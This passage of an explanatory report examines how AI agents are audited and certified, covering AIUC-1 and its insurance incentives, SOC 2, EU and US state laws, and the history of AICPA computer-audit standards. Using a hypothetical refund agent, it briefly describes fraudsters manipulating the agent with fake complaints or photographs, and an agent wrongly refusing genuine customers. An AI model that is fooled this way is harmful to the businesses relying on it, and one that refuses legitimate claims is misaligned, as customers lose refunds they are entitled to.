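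The argument depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Suppose, using invented figures, that AIUC would earn $40,000 from certifying and insuring the careless shop, and that the shop's agent would cause $100,000 in expected claims. If AIUC paid all the claims, it would lose $60,000 by certifying the shop. If insurers at Lloyd's carried 80% of the risk, AIUC would pay only $20,000 in claims and would gain $20,000. Those insurers would presumably notice eventually and demand better testing or a higher price, but that could take years of claims. AIUC could address this concern by publishing how the risk is actually split.

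Insurance also covers only some of the harm. AIUC pays no claims for a certified company that hasn't bought a policy from it. It also pays nothing when an agent refuses a customer who really did receive a broken lamp and the customer gives up, so an insurer might even prefer an agent that refuses too often.

Supporters can point to an encouraging precedent in the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, which sent engineers to examine the boilers it insured. Explosions were expensive and hard to hide, so the company had good reason to find corroded plates before a boiler exploded.

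Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s, is a closer parallel because it put a mark on products that passed. Red Anvil Creative (2026), a blog, reports that an association of insurers first funded the laboratory and that insurers would not cover equipment that failed its tests, so the mark became hard to avoid well before cities wrote it into building codes. The blog's account is brief and probably oversimplified, and it also mentions later conflicts of interest involving the laboratory's largest funders. Still, the early laboratory had an advantage over AIUC because it served many insurers and did not sell policies itself, so insurers that lost money on badly tested products could complain or stop relying on the mark.

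Cyber insurance has a weaker record. For years, many insurers judged a customer's security largely from a questionnaire the customer filled in. They became much stricter only after many customers had been attacked and ransomware claims had risen sharply around 2020. In response, they raised prices, limited cover and began to require measures such as a second proof of identity at login.

Agents look more like computer networks than boilers because they face attackers who adapt. A fraudster who fails with one message will try another. One successful message could also work on every shop that uses the same model, which would produce many claims at once and leave little time to learn from the first. In its advice to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recognizes the danger of common dependencies and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false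 confidence". If AIUC's scenarios left out a type of attack, all the agents it had certified could be vulnerable to it, and its insurance business could be exposed to the losses.

So insurance probably gives AIUC some incentive to test well, and a stronger one than an auditor paid a flat fee has. But insurance is a poor substitute for an outside check on the certifier.

### Comparing certificates and matching tests to use

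Frequent revision helps a standard keep up with attackers, but it makes certificates harder to compare. According to MCP Shield, a website about the security of agents' connections to outside tools, the second-quarter 2026 revision made it mandatory to monitor third parties' access. A company certified in March and one certified in July could therefore display the same mark after meeting different requirements. The March certificate might still be valid the following February. Zeltser adds that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should also ask for the latest quarterly test.

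AIUC itself suggests a fairly simple remedy, which is for a record of assurance to state the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, and any open findings. A retailer could then see that one shop met the spring version and another the summer version, and ask about the difference.

Updating a standard quickly also gives people less time to object. The AICPA is giving the public 79 days to comment on its draft criteria. A quarter lasts about 91 days, so AIUC could not hold a consultation that long in each quarterly cycle and still have much time to draft the text and consider the replies. Its consortium can review changes faster, but a small company that would have to comply may not belong to it.

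The harder objection is that the tests may not resemble the agent's real work. Somebody has to choose the scenarios and decide how many failures are acceptable, and 5,000 crude attempts to make the agent swear wouldn't show whether it would be fooled by a plausible photograph of somebody else's broken lamp. Defenders of AIUC-1 therefore overstate their case when they say in the podcast that the standard can't become a cheap commodity because an agent either passes thousands of adversarial scans or doesn't. AIUC-1 does allow tests of risks that the customer defines, so the shop could ask for fake photographs, but a shop that mainly wanted the certificate might not.

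The scope of the certificate raises the same problem. Zeltser observes that AIUC-1 leaves the term "AI agent" undefined and lets the vendor decide which agent to submit, with which tools and data. Suppose the software company that makes the refund agent gets a certificate for a version with a $50 limit and a strict policy, and the shop then raises the limit to $500 and tells the agent to be generous to regular customers. AIUC agrees that such a certificate would not show that the shop's version is safe. It told the Financial Stability Board that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a particular use is properly set up. It also listed changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a different model and the two changes the shop made, new instructions and a higher transaction limit.

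The marketing has been less careful. When Fieldguide received its certificate in May 2026, Dattani said auditors could now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy". Two months later, AIUC wrote that neither certification nor assurance should imply a guarantee of safety. KPMG, which obtained a certificate for an agent that interviews its staff, was more cautious from the start. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli said the certificate was evidence of rigour but did not eliminate risk, CFO Dive reported.

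## The view that voluntary reports will not constrain agents without legal force

Sceptics of voluntary assurance doubt that a better standard would help much, whether it came from the AICPA or AIUC. They expect most companies to buy the cheapest report their customers will accept, which would leave careful auditors with little work. They think agents will get thorough audits only where the law requires them and somebody other than the audited company controls the auditor.

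The worry predates AI agents. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how outside audits of AI might work, warned that nondisclosure agreements, financial conflicts and competition for business could compromise auditors hired by technology companies. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, joined the complaints about fast, cheap SOC 2 reports and cited allegations of fabrication against the start-up Delve, which Delve denies. Chio's company sells software for checking vendors, so it would benefit if buyers trusted SOC 2 less.

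### Why a cheap audit might win

The argument starts from the fact that the shop picks the firm that audits its refund agent, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the firm again. An auditor who sends 200 fake complaints and reports that 30 worked may lose the client to one who sends only two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a significant risk of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate.

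Defenders of voluntary reports accept that the client pays, but deny that this determines the result. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* summarises a joint report in which the AICPA and its Canadian counterpart stress that accountants follow professional standards, while technology consultancies may not. An accountant who signs a false opinion can lose a licence, but that threat works best against outright dishonesty. An accountant who tests an agent with two fake complaints instead of 200 breaks no clear rule, and the two bodies themselves concede that accountants lack suitable criteria for AI.

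The sceptics also assume that buyers can't tell a careful audit from a careless one. Defenders have a better answer here, since a Type 2 report lists the auditor's tests for a retailer to read. However, a line such as "tested resistance to manipulation, no exceptions noted" wouldn't show how many attempts the auditor made or how clever they were. Buyers don't learn much from experience either, since an agent may go a year without a scandal only because fraudsters targeted others. Whether buyers can judge an audit probably matters more than who pays, because a buyer who could judge quality would reject a lenient report whoever had paid for it.

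If buyers can't judge quality, a cheap report should win about as many sales as a careful one. In an invented example, a careful audit costs the shop $60,000 and a superficial one costs $15,000. Either would help the shop win five retailers, each worth $20,000 a year in profit, so the superficial audit leaves it $45,000 better off. That advantage falls to $25,000 if one retailer reads the tests and refuses to buy, and to $5,000 if two do. The careful audit is more profitable only if at least three of the five would refuse the superficial one. The argument can therefore hold even when a fair number of buyers read the reports closely.

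Of the sceptics' premises, defenders deny this one most firmly. AIUC argues that its insurance makes weak tests expensive for the certifier, and a large customer can insist on an auditor it trusts. In the example, three demanding retailers would be enough to change the shop's choice without any law. The sceptics are more likely to be right about an agent that a software company rents to thousands of small shops, because few of those shops have anyone who could assess the tests.

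The last premise is that the company chooses what the auditor examines. The shop can leave processing integrity out of its SOC 2 report, or submit its most harmless agent for certification. Defenders of voluntary reports mostly don't dispute this, but reply that the report states its scope, which again helps only the buyers who read it.

### What the law could change

A legal duty to get an audit would not be enough. In the example above, shops that had to have a report would still buy the $15,000 one, including those that had previously gone without. Brundage and colleagues note that wider requirements could encourage auditors to "churn out" low-quality work. The case for legal force is much stronger when the law also covers how auditors are appointed and supervised, and what they can access.

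A listed company in the US must have its accounts audited and can't exclude its debts from the audit. The company still pays the auditor, and its audit committee still picks the auditor, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditor's work. This supervision means the auditor has to satisfy experts who aren't its customers, which weakens the premise that nobody can see audit quality.

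*Outsider Oversight* goes further and argues for letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or for paying auditors from a central fund. An oversight board could also rotate auditors, discipline them and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit. In the refund agent's case, every vendor of payment agents might pay into a fund, and the board might assign each vendor a testing firm. A firm that found 30 successful frauds would then not risk losing a client. A randomised trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat lends this idea some support, but nobody has tried it with AI at any scale. Brundage and colleagues consider regulator-run funds, industry levies and payment by insurers, but recommend only more research on which would work.

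Access is the other thing a law could secure. The shop's auditor usually can't examine the company that supplies the model, and a voluntary auditor who asks that company for confidential records may simply get a refusal. Brundage and colleagues, whose lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, want auditors of the most capable ("frontier") models to see model internals, training processes and governance records, and to interview staff. They rank audits by four assurance levels:

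- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more confidential information and covers the company as a whole. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

They also propose that an audit's findings lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. A clean result for the refund agent would expire the day the shop switched models, instead of staying on the shop's website until the next annual review.

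The paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the PCAOB, a non-profit body whose standards need government approval and which can revoke accreditation. But it would keep auditing in private hands and encourage it partly through insurance and government purchasing. Two of the paper's many contributors work at AIUC. The paper is therefore better read as a plan to strengthen private audits than as a case against them.

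David Manheim and colleagues were more worried about the standards themselves. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues that a growing number of inconsistent audit standards could do harm, and proposes a permanent board to write standards and update them as the technology changes.

Another proposal relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a state licenses or designates to check AI systems. In a statement that the advocacy group Fathom published, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University described the division of labour as "government sets the safety outcomes, licensed experts verify whether those outcomes are met". For example, a state might limit how often a payment agent may pay a fraudulent claim and let each verifier devise its own tests. Verifiers could then update their tests without a new law, and the state could withdraw the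 licence of any verifier that was too lenient with its clients.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes an early draft of California's SB 813 under which companies could volunteer for certification and receive civil immunity for harm caused by their certified AI. Immunity would have attracted many companies, but it would also have made a lenient verifier more valuable to them and made compensation less likely for customers whom an agent had wrongly refused.

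### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers agents but mostly doesn't require an outside party to assess them. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, agents have no separate category but fall under the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on how a company uses it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places a customer service agent that processes refunds under the transparency rules, which require a company to tell people they are dealing with an AI system. The agent would become high-risk if the company built it into credit or insurance decisions. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk from the outset. The law firm Arthur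 Cox says that, under draft Commission guidelines, linked agents would also count as high-risk if their combined actions served a high-risk purpose.

Even the hiring agent's provider can do its own conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43*, which gives the rules as they stood before the 2026 amendments, prescribes self-assessment for seven of the eight listed areas of high-risk use. In the eighth, biometrics, the provider needs a notified body (an outside assessor designated by a national government) unless it has fully applied the relevant technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the product's existing procedure, which may involve a notified body. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but must first consider whether self-assessment works and whether enough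 notified bodies are available.

The model behind the refund agent may get more outside scrutiny than the agent itself. Brundage and colleagues note that signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models must have independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Those evaluations cover severe risks from the model. They wouldn't cover the shop's instructions to the agent or the $100 limit.

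The Act's technical standards are late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write such standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated by its research service in October 2026). The first standard, on quality management, took effect in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The others are still in development.

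To speed things up, the two bodies decided to let six of the most delayed drafts go straight to publication after a positive vote, skipping a later stage. CEN and CENELEC (2025) called this exceptional and temporary. There are also complaints about openness. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho addressed how the standards bodies work in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in late November.

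There is little sign so far that the drafters have used the delay in the standards to catch up with agents. Nannini and colleagues report that recent catalogues of attacks on agents arrived too late for the cybersecurity draft. They also quote a forecast by the think tank The Future Society that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

Missing standards were also one reason the EU postponed the rules for hiring agents and similar systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products will follow in August 2028.

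### US state laws

As of December 2026, no US state has a requirement in effect for outside audits of AI models. Illinois will be the first, in 2028, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law firm calls the Illinois act the only US AI law with such a requirement, but New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The city's law would not apply to the refund agent. The table shows how the main state laws would treat it.

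| Law | Starts | Does it cover the refund agent? | Does it require an outside party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York acts on frontier AI transparency | January 2026 and January 2027 | No, only the developer of the underlying model, if it is large enough | No |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | No, only the developer of the underlying model, if it is large enough | Yes, every year |
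| California SB 813 | January 2027, with criteria for IVOs due by January 2028 | Yes, if the shop volunteers | No |
| California AB 1405 | Register of auditors due by January 2029 | Only if the shop buys an audit of the kind the law defines | No, but the auditor must register |

The Illinois duty applies to very large developers. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates the signed one set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk clearly includes agents, since it lists cyberattacks and theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. But a single incident has to cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which would take over 11 million wrongful refunds of $90 each.

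Under the same text, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials. Illinois has therefore made audits mandatory and addressed auditors' access, but a developer can still replace an auditor it finds too strict. The state may not notice, because the developer can redact the report before submitting it, and DLA Piper found no explicit right for officials to see the full version. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations, which is under 1% of the revenue of even the smallest company covered.

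The final text of California's SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no longer offers immunity. A court may treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. The law lets a company pay the independent verification organization (IVO) that assesses it, and states that nobody has to hire one. Without immunity or a requirement, it is unclear why many companies would volunteer except to please customers, and companies with that aim can already get a SOC 2 report or an AIUC-1 certificate.

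AB 1405 may have more effect on auditors' behaviour. It requires registered auditors to meet independence rules, lets the public report misconduct, and from 2029 bars unregistered people from selling or conducting the audits it covers (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Accountants are partly exempt because the state already licenses them.

Other states are further behind. Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs, and Connecticut's legislature has passed a pilot scheme. A bipartisan federal discussion draft would require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed IVOs. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that OpenAI prefers a federal requirement for independent assessments to state ones.

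### Too few auditors, slow laws and weak tests

The shortage of qualified people is a serious obstacle to any broad mandate. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that evaluate frontier AI safety employ only a few hundred people full time. METR, one of the best-known, has roughly 21 to 50 staff. That may be enough for the few companies that Illinois covers, at least at the lower assurance levels, but it would be far too few to assess every shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds.

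Testing a refund agent takes less specialised expertise than testing whether a frontier model can help build weapons, so accounting and security firms could do much of it after some training. A legislature could also begin by requiring audits of agents that can move large sums. The best defence of California's two laws is that they create a supply of recognised auditors before anyone has to hire one. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she saw them as a first step towards "more required or expected audits". If audits never become mandatory, however, California will have little more than a list of auditors.

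Good evidence supports the second objection, that law is slow. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the rules for agents used in hiring will apply more than six and a half years later. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, which fits agents poorly. However, the EU's 2026 amendments took only about eight months from proposal to entry into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Their most prominent change was a postponement, which is presumably easier to agree on than a new test.

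A law can avoid some of this delay by setting the duty and leaving someone else to specify the tests. The Illinois text requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That wording won't go out of date, but frontier AI has hardly any generally accepted auditing standards, so each auditor would have to decide how much testing is enough. Manheim's standards board would provide these standards if it worked faster than CEN and CENELEC.

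A mandate can also entrench a weak test. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that New York City's law gives auditors reason to meet only the minimum independence rules, even if those are too weak. This could lead to "audit-washing", where an audit distracts from the harm it was supposed to prevent or even excuses it. A voluntary certificate can have the same effect, but customers can abandon one they no longer trust, while companies must keep paying for a legally required audit until the legislature changes the law.

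Illinois may run into this problem. Its auditors will check whether a developer has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks, but each developer writes its own framework. The earlier text listed ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but let the developer set those thresholds. A developer that set them too high and followed its framework could pass its audit every year.

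## How accounting standards caught up with computers, outsourcing and the cloud

Accountants have had to adapt to three technologies that made their clients' records harder to examine directly. Computers moved the records from ledgers to magnetic tape, outsourcing moved them to another company's premises, and the cloud moved them to data centres that customers rarely visit. The AICPA eventually responded to each, and the dates of its responses give a first measure of how long assurance standards take to catch up with new technology.

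Much of this history concerns audits of financial statements, because SOC 2 grew out of them. The AICPA wrote the rules for these audits in numbered Statements on Auditing Standards (SAS).

### Auditing around the computer

Davis's *Auditing & EDP* (1968), a book the AICPA published on electronic data processing (EDP), dates the first installation of a computer in a business to 1954. Early systems mostly did what clerks had done and printed the results, so auditors could check the printout without examining the program. To audit a payroll, they picked some employees, calculated their pay by hand from the time sheets and compared it with the printed figures. Accountants called this "auditing around the computer". Davis avoided the phrase because it might suggest that an auditor could ignore the machine, but he accepted the method for simple systems.

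One of his own cases shows what the method could miss. A programmer at a company that processed a bank's data sometimes ran the computer as well. He altered the program so that its list of overdrawn accounts left out his own account, which he then overdrew. Nobody noticed until the computer broke down and staff had to prepare the list by hand. An auditor who traced every account on the printed list back to the bank's records would have found no errors, because the programmer's account was not on the list. The auditor might have exposed the fraud by starting from the accounts instead of the list, or by asking why the company let a programmer run the computer.

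Computers took a while to become common. Davis dates the popular business computers to the early 1960s, and more than half of the machines in place in mid-1967 had been there less than three years. The lag in accounting standards can therefore be measured from 1954 or from about 1962.

In March 1966 the AICPA's president appointed a task force on computer auditing, chaired by Davis, and the book came out two years later. It counts as the first guidance in this history, although the AICPA's Richard Nest wrote in the preface that it set no standards and was not an official position.

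### What SAS 3 required

In 1974 the AICPA issued the official rule, SAS 3, *Effects of EDP on the auditor's study and evaluation of internal control*. Auditors already had to evaluate a client's internal controls before deciding how much else to check. SAS 3 required them to include the computer in that evaluation whenever a client used one for significant accounting work, even if an outside company ran it.

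SAS 3 also divided computer controls into general controls, which affect every program, and application controls, which apply to one task. A rule that programmers may not operate the machine is a general control. A check in a payroll program that rejects a time sheet for 190 hours in a week is an application control.

After 1974, auditors could still work around the computer by checking its printouts, but they now had to look at its controls first. They might choose the printouts because the controls were weak or expensive to test.

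Practice changed slowly, although the AICPA followed SAS 3 with a guide, *Auditor's study and evaluation of internal control in EDP systems* (1977), and a draft of another, *Computer assisted audit techniques* (1978). In June 1977, *The Importance of EDP Audit and Control*, in the newsletter EDP Analyzer, reported that procedures for controlling and auditing computers were still not widely understood or practised. Only 15% of the corporations in one poll that year had a computer audit function, according to *Computer Technology and Auditing* by ISACA, the association of IT auditors, which gives no details of the poll. The figure also concerns companies' own auditors, whereas SAS 3 applied to outside accountants, so it is only indirect evidence of how well those accountants followed the standard.

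In supplemental standards that took effect in January 1980, the GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, set government auditors the more ambitious goal of helping to review new data systems during their design, though it admitted that this would not always be feasible. Davis had recommended similar reviews in 1968, because an auditor who spots a missing control during design can get it added before the system processes any data.

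In July 1985, the AICPA was still discussing computers as an issue for the future. In *Response to the Issue Widespread Computerization and Automation of Business Operations* (1985), one of its subcommittees cited a forecast that information technology would revolutionize business practice within two decades.

### Whether Equity Funding caused SAS 3

Histories of computer auditing often trace the new rules to the collapse of Equity Funding, a company that sold mutual funds and life insurance. The fraud there became public in the spring of 1973 and SAS 3 followed in 1974, so the story sounds plausible. A longer list of dates makes it much less so:

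- March 1966: the AICPA appoints its task force on computer auditing.
- 1970 to 1972: an AICPA advisory committee works on auditing computer systems.
- November 1972: the AICPA issues a general statement on evaluating internal control, which SAS 3 later extends to computers.
- March 1973: press reports question Equity Funding's accounts, and the company files for bankruptcy on 4 April.
- May 1973: the AICPA's board calls for a special committee on the fraud.
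- November 1973: the AICPA's computer auditing committee signs off the preface to a guide on data-processing companies.
- 1974: the AICPA publishes that guide and SAS 3.
- 1975: the special committee reports.

The committee's dates come from the AICPA's guide, *Audits of service-center-produced records* (1974, reprinted in 1980). The November 1972 date comes from a list of older pronouncements, *Statements on Auditing Procedure*. These dates show that the AICPA had been working on computer auditing for seven years when the scandal broke. The publicity may have hurried the drafters of SAS 3 or made approval easier, but it can't have started the work.

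The special committee's findings further weaken the popular story. Equity Funding's main product let customers borrow against their mutual fund shares to pay for life insurance. Employees recorded loans that nobody had taken out, and from 1969 they also invented insurance policies. They passed the risk on these policies to other insurers, who paid cash for the first year but expected premiums in later years. To pay those premiums, they invented more policies. By the end of 1972, about $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion of life insurance on the books was fictitious, according to the AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975).

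The computer mainly helped to hide this. For the 1972 audit, employees used it to print a list of genuine loans, repeating them until the total matched the false figure in the accounts. They left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number, so one loan ending in 213 could appear many times and look like several loans. If an auditor picked the same loan twice, employees produced papers for another loan with the same balance and last three digits, or forged them.

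The remedy required no knowledge of programming. An auditor who had insisted on a list with full names and numbers would have seen the same borrowers repeated. The committee regarded asking for such a list as a customary procedure, along with writing to borrowers to confirm what they owed.

Some of the deception had little to do with the computer. Employees rented an office in Chicago under a name very close to that of a real bank, so that they could answer the auditors' letter about $24 million of nonexistent bonds. The auditors forgot to post the letter, and the employees waited anxiously for several days.

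The committee called the affair a "computer-assisted fraud" and concluded that auditors could have detected it without computer audit techniques. It recommended no new standards for computer records. Its main suggestion was that the AICPA consider whether life insurance auditors should sometimes write to policyholders.

The AICPA had reasons to welcome this conclusion. Investors and others had filed scores of lawsuits, and a finding that its standards were inadequate would have embarrassed it. But the conclusion was bad for Equity Funding's auditors, because it implied that ordinary procedures, properly applied, would probably have exposed the fraud. The committee did not examine what those auditors had done.

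The committee may have seen no need for new computer standards because SAS 3 had appeared the year before, so the missing recommendation doesn't rule out that the fraud led to SAS 3. But the timing doesn't explain why the committee thought manual procedures would have been enough.

### SAS 48, 80 and 94

SAS 3 lasted ten years as a separate standard before the AICPA replaced it with SAS 48, *Effects of computer processing on the examination of financial statements* (1984), which moved the subject into the general auditing standards. When planning any audit, auditors now had to consider how the client processed its accounting data and whether they needed a computer specialist. A separate standard for AI agents may also be temporary.

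The next change affected how auditors chose between two kinds of evidence. A substantive test checks a figure directly, such as by asking a customer whether they owe $5,000. A test of controls checks the procedure that produced the figure. An auditor who distrusted a client's computer could often skip testing the controls and do more substantive tests instead, which was a more accepted form of auditing around the machine.

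This became riskier as paper disappeared. An auditor may find that a company's orders, invoices and delivery notes agree, but if they exist only as computer records, one faulty program or dishonest employee could have produced all three. James Brown, who led the AICPA's work on electronic evidence, pointed out that alterations are often detectable on paper but may be virtually impossible to see in a computer file.

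Brown's group drafted SAS 80, which updated a standard on audit evidence. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *SAS no. 80* (1997), that standard dated from August 1980, and the project to update it began as a paper from the AICPA's committee of IT specialists. SAS 80 recognized that substantive tests alone might not be enough when a client kept significant information electronically. In that case, the auditor would normally test the controls as well. An auditor who still couldn't get enough evidence had to qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Auditors also had to consider how long the evidence would exist, because a system that constantly updates its records may not keep the old versions.

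In April 2001 the AICPA issued SAS 94, which went further by requiring auditors who planned to rely on substantive tests alone to be satisfied that those tests would be effective. The standard took effect for periods beginning on or after 1 June 2001, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IT and the Audit* (2001). Auditors also had to understand both the automated and the manual steps a client used to prepare its financial statements. Because a program usually treats similar transactions alike, SAS 94 allowed less extensive testing of automated controls.

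The full text, the AICPA's *The Effect of Information Technology on the Auditor's Consideration of Internal Control* (2001), marks the new passages in bold italics. They list risks that Davis would have recognized, such as unauthorized changes to programs. They also cover newer systems in which many users share one database, where weak control at a single entry point could put all the data at risk.

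In 2001, SAS 94 first required auditors who chose not to test computer controls to give a reason. This was 27 years after SAS 3 and 47 years after the first business computer, though the AICPA could reasonably say that auditors had been able to evaluate those controls throughout that time.

### One auditor for a shared service centre

Outsourcing began almost as early as business computing. In 1957 IBM set up a subsidiary, the Service Bureau Corporation, to process other companies' data, and by 1961 the payroll company ADP was using mainframe computers for its clients. Such companies, then known as service centres, suited businesses that couldn't justify buying their own computer.

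They were awkward for auditors because the client's records, and some of its controls, sat inside a legally separate company.

Davis devoted a chapter to service centres in 1968. In the 1974 guide, the AICPA's computer auditing committee proposed a "third-party review", in which one independent auditor examined the centre and the customers' auditors used the resulting report. The committee thought this might suit centres that ran one standard program for many customers with little variation. A review of a payroll program, for example, would then be useful to every customer whose payroll it processed.

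The guide set out the scope of a review, the period it should cover and what the report should contain, and it included a sample report. Today's SOC reports recognizably follow this arrangement. The AICPA told members they might have to justify departing from the guide, even though it wasn't a standard.

In 1982 the AICPA turned the idea into a standard, SAS 44, with instructions for the auditors who wrote these reports and those who relied on them. SAS 70 replaced it in April 1992 and applied to reports dated after March 1993. The AICPA describes SAS 70 as guidance for auditing a company that "uses a service organization to process certain transactions" and for reporting on such an organization to other auditors.

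SAS 70 relied on the customer's auditor to decide whether the service company had chosen the right control objectives. The service company's own auditor checked whether its controls met those objectives. A payroll company, for example, might set objectives to calculate tax correctly and to pay only people on the customer's staff list. The customer's auditor would know what else mattered for the accounts and could ask about anything missing.

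SAS 70 reports probably became common only after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made managers of listed companies report on their controls over financial reporting. Some of those controls were at service companies, so managers needed evidence about them.

### SAS 70 reports as proof of security

Many companies that rented out software and servers over the internet also used SAS 70 reports to answer customers who wanted to know whether their data was safe. Some advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although no such certification existed.

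A hypothetical hosting company shows why this was misleading. It chooses two objectives: that only authorized staff enter the data centre, and that operators run customers' jobs on time. The auditor tests the controls for a year and finds no problems. The company has no working backups and encrypts nothing, but the opinion is still clean because neither objective covers backups or encryption. A purchasing manager who sees "SAS 70 certified" on the company's website has no way of knowing this.

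The research firm Gartner criticized the practice in a June 2010 report and a July press release, which InsuranceNewsNet published as *Gartner Says SAS 70 Is Not Proof of Security, Continuity or Privacy* (2010). Its analyst Jay Heiser said a vendor's claim to be certified showed "either ignorance or deception". He added that a Type 2 report proved only that the provider carried out the controls it had paid the auditor to evaluate.

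Gartner's analysts thought that a SAS 70 Type 2 report gave a very high degree of assurance about the controls the auditor had examined, but they objected to the assumption that these were the controls the customer needed. In financial reporting, the customer's auditor could be expected to notice missing controls, but the analysts saw no such safeguard for cloud services.

Accountants replied that SAS 70 was not to blame for its misuse. Chris Schellman, who had led more than 500 of these audits, made the case in Accounting Today's *Gartner Report on SAS 70 Audits Creates Confusion*. He argued that Gartner itself blamed "misuse and ignorance", and that a SAS 70 audit worked well for its intended purpose. He considered its flexibility a strength because auditors could use it for many kinds of business. His firm, now Schellman, was then called SAS 70 Solutions, so he had an obvious interest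 in defending the product.

He was right about what SAS 70 was for. But he also reported that customers had begun asking providers which "controls standard" their audit was based on, and he called such questions illogical. It was sensible for customers to ask what a provider's security had been measured against. The question was illogical only under the rules of SAS 70, where each provider set its own objectives and so there was no general answer.

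### SSAE 16 and the first SOC 2 reports

The AICPA had already written a replacement by the time of Gartner's report. It issued Statement on Standards for Attestation Engagements (SSAE) 16 in April 2010, to take effect on 15 June 2011. Gartner's press release mentions the new standard, so the criticism can't have prompted it.

The lawyers Kevin Boyle and Brian Meenagh explained the changes in *Goodbye SAS70, Hello SSAE16* (2011), published by the Society for Computers and Law. The AICPA wanted to bring its rules closer to an international standard, ISAE 3402. It split SAS 70 into SSAE 16, for the service company's auditor, and a separate standard for the customer's auditor. The service company's management now had to make a written assertion about its controls, much like the one OneTrust made in its SOC 2 report. In a Type 2 report, the auditor's whole opinion had to cover the full period,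 whereas under SAS 70 part of it had applied to a single date.

These changes did not address the misuse. Companies still chose their own objectives under SSAE 16, and one that had advertised itself as "SAS 70 certified" could have switched to advertising itself as "SSAE 16 certified" and continued to mislead customers.

The AICPA addressed that problem with SOC 2, which it introduced in 2011 alongside SOC 3. Reports under SSAE 16 became SOC 1 reports and remained tied to financial reporting, while SOC 2 used criteria that the AICPA set in advance. The hosting company could still leave the availability category out of its report, but if it included it, it could no longer leave out backups by not mentioning them.

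Most of the parts of SOC 2 already existed. In 2010 Gartner listed several alternatives to SAS 70, including the AICPA's SysTrust and WebTrust seals and AT Section 101, a flexible attestation standard. The first SOC 2 reports used AT Section 101 and the existing Trust Services principles and criteria. The AICPA mainly had to combine them, explain how to report the results and choose a name that buyers would recognize.

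Boyle and Meenagh thought SOC 3 might become the certification for stored customer data that SAS 70 had been falsely presented as, since companies could post SOC 3 reports on their websites. Buyers came to rely on SOC 2 instead, probably in part because a SOC 3 report leaves out the detailed tests.

SOC 2 soon had support from the cloud industry. *CSA Drafts New SOC Position Paper* (Agcaoili and Barton, 2013) reported that the Cloud Security Alliance considered a SOC 2 Type 2 report likely to meet the needs of most cloud users. The Alliance recommended adding its own list of cloud controls as extra criteria. People from the AICPA and several accounting firms had helped write this advice, so the endorsement wasn't independent. The recommendation is still a precedent for the AICPA's joint offering with AIUC, which also adds a specialist standard to SOC 2.

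### The 2017 criteria and the 2022 points of focus

The next major change came in 2017, when the AICPA rebuilt the criteria around COSO's general framework of internal control. This gave more prominence to risk assessment, which is now the basis for arguing that SOC 2 already covers AI agents. The AICPA published the draft in September 2016 and let companies use the old criteria until mid-December 2018, so the change took about 27 months from draft to compulsory use. The 2026 draft has a shorter timetable of about 14 months.

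The 2022 revision was quicker because it changed only the points of focus. The new point on data recovery came about two years after the rise in ransomware claims. Points of focus have no compulsory adoption date in the usual sense, so the new one may have affected some reports within months and had no visible effect on others.

### The five dates for each technology

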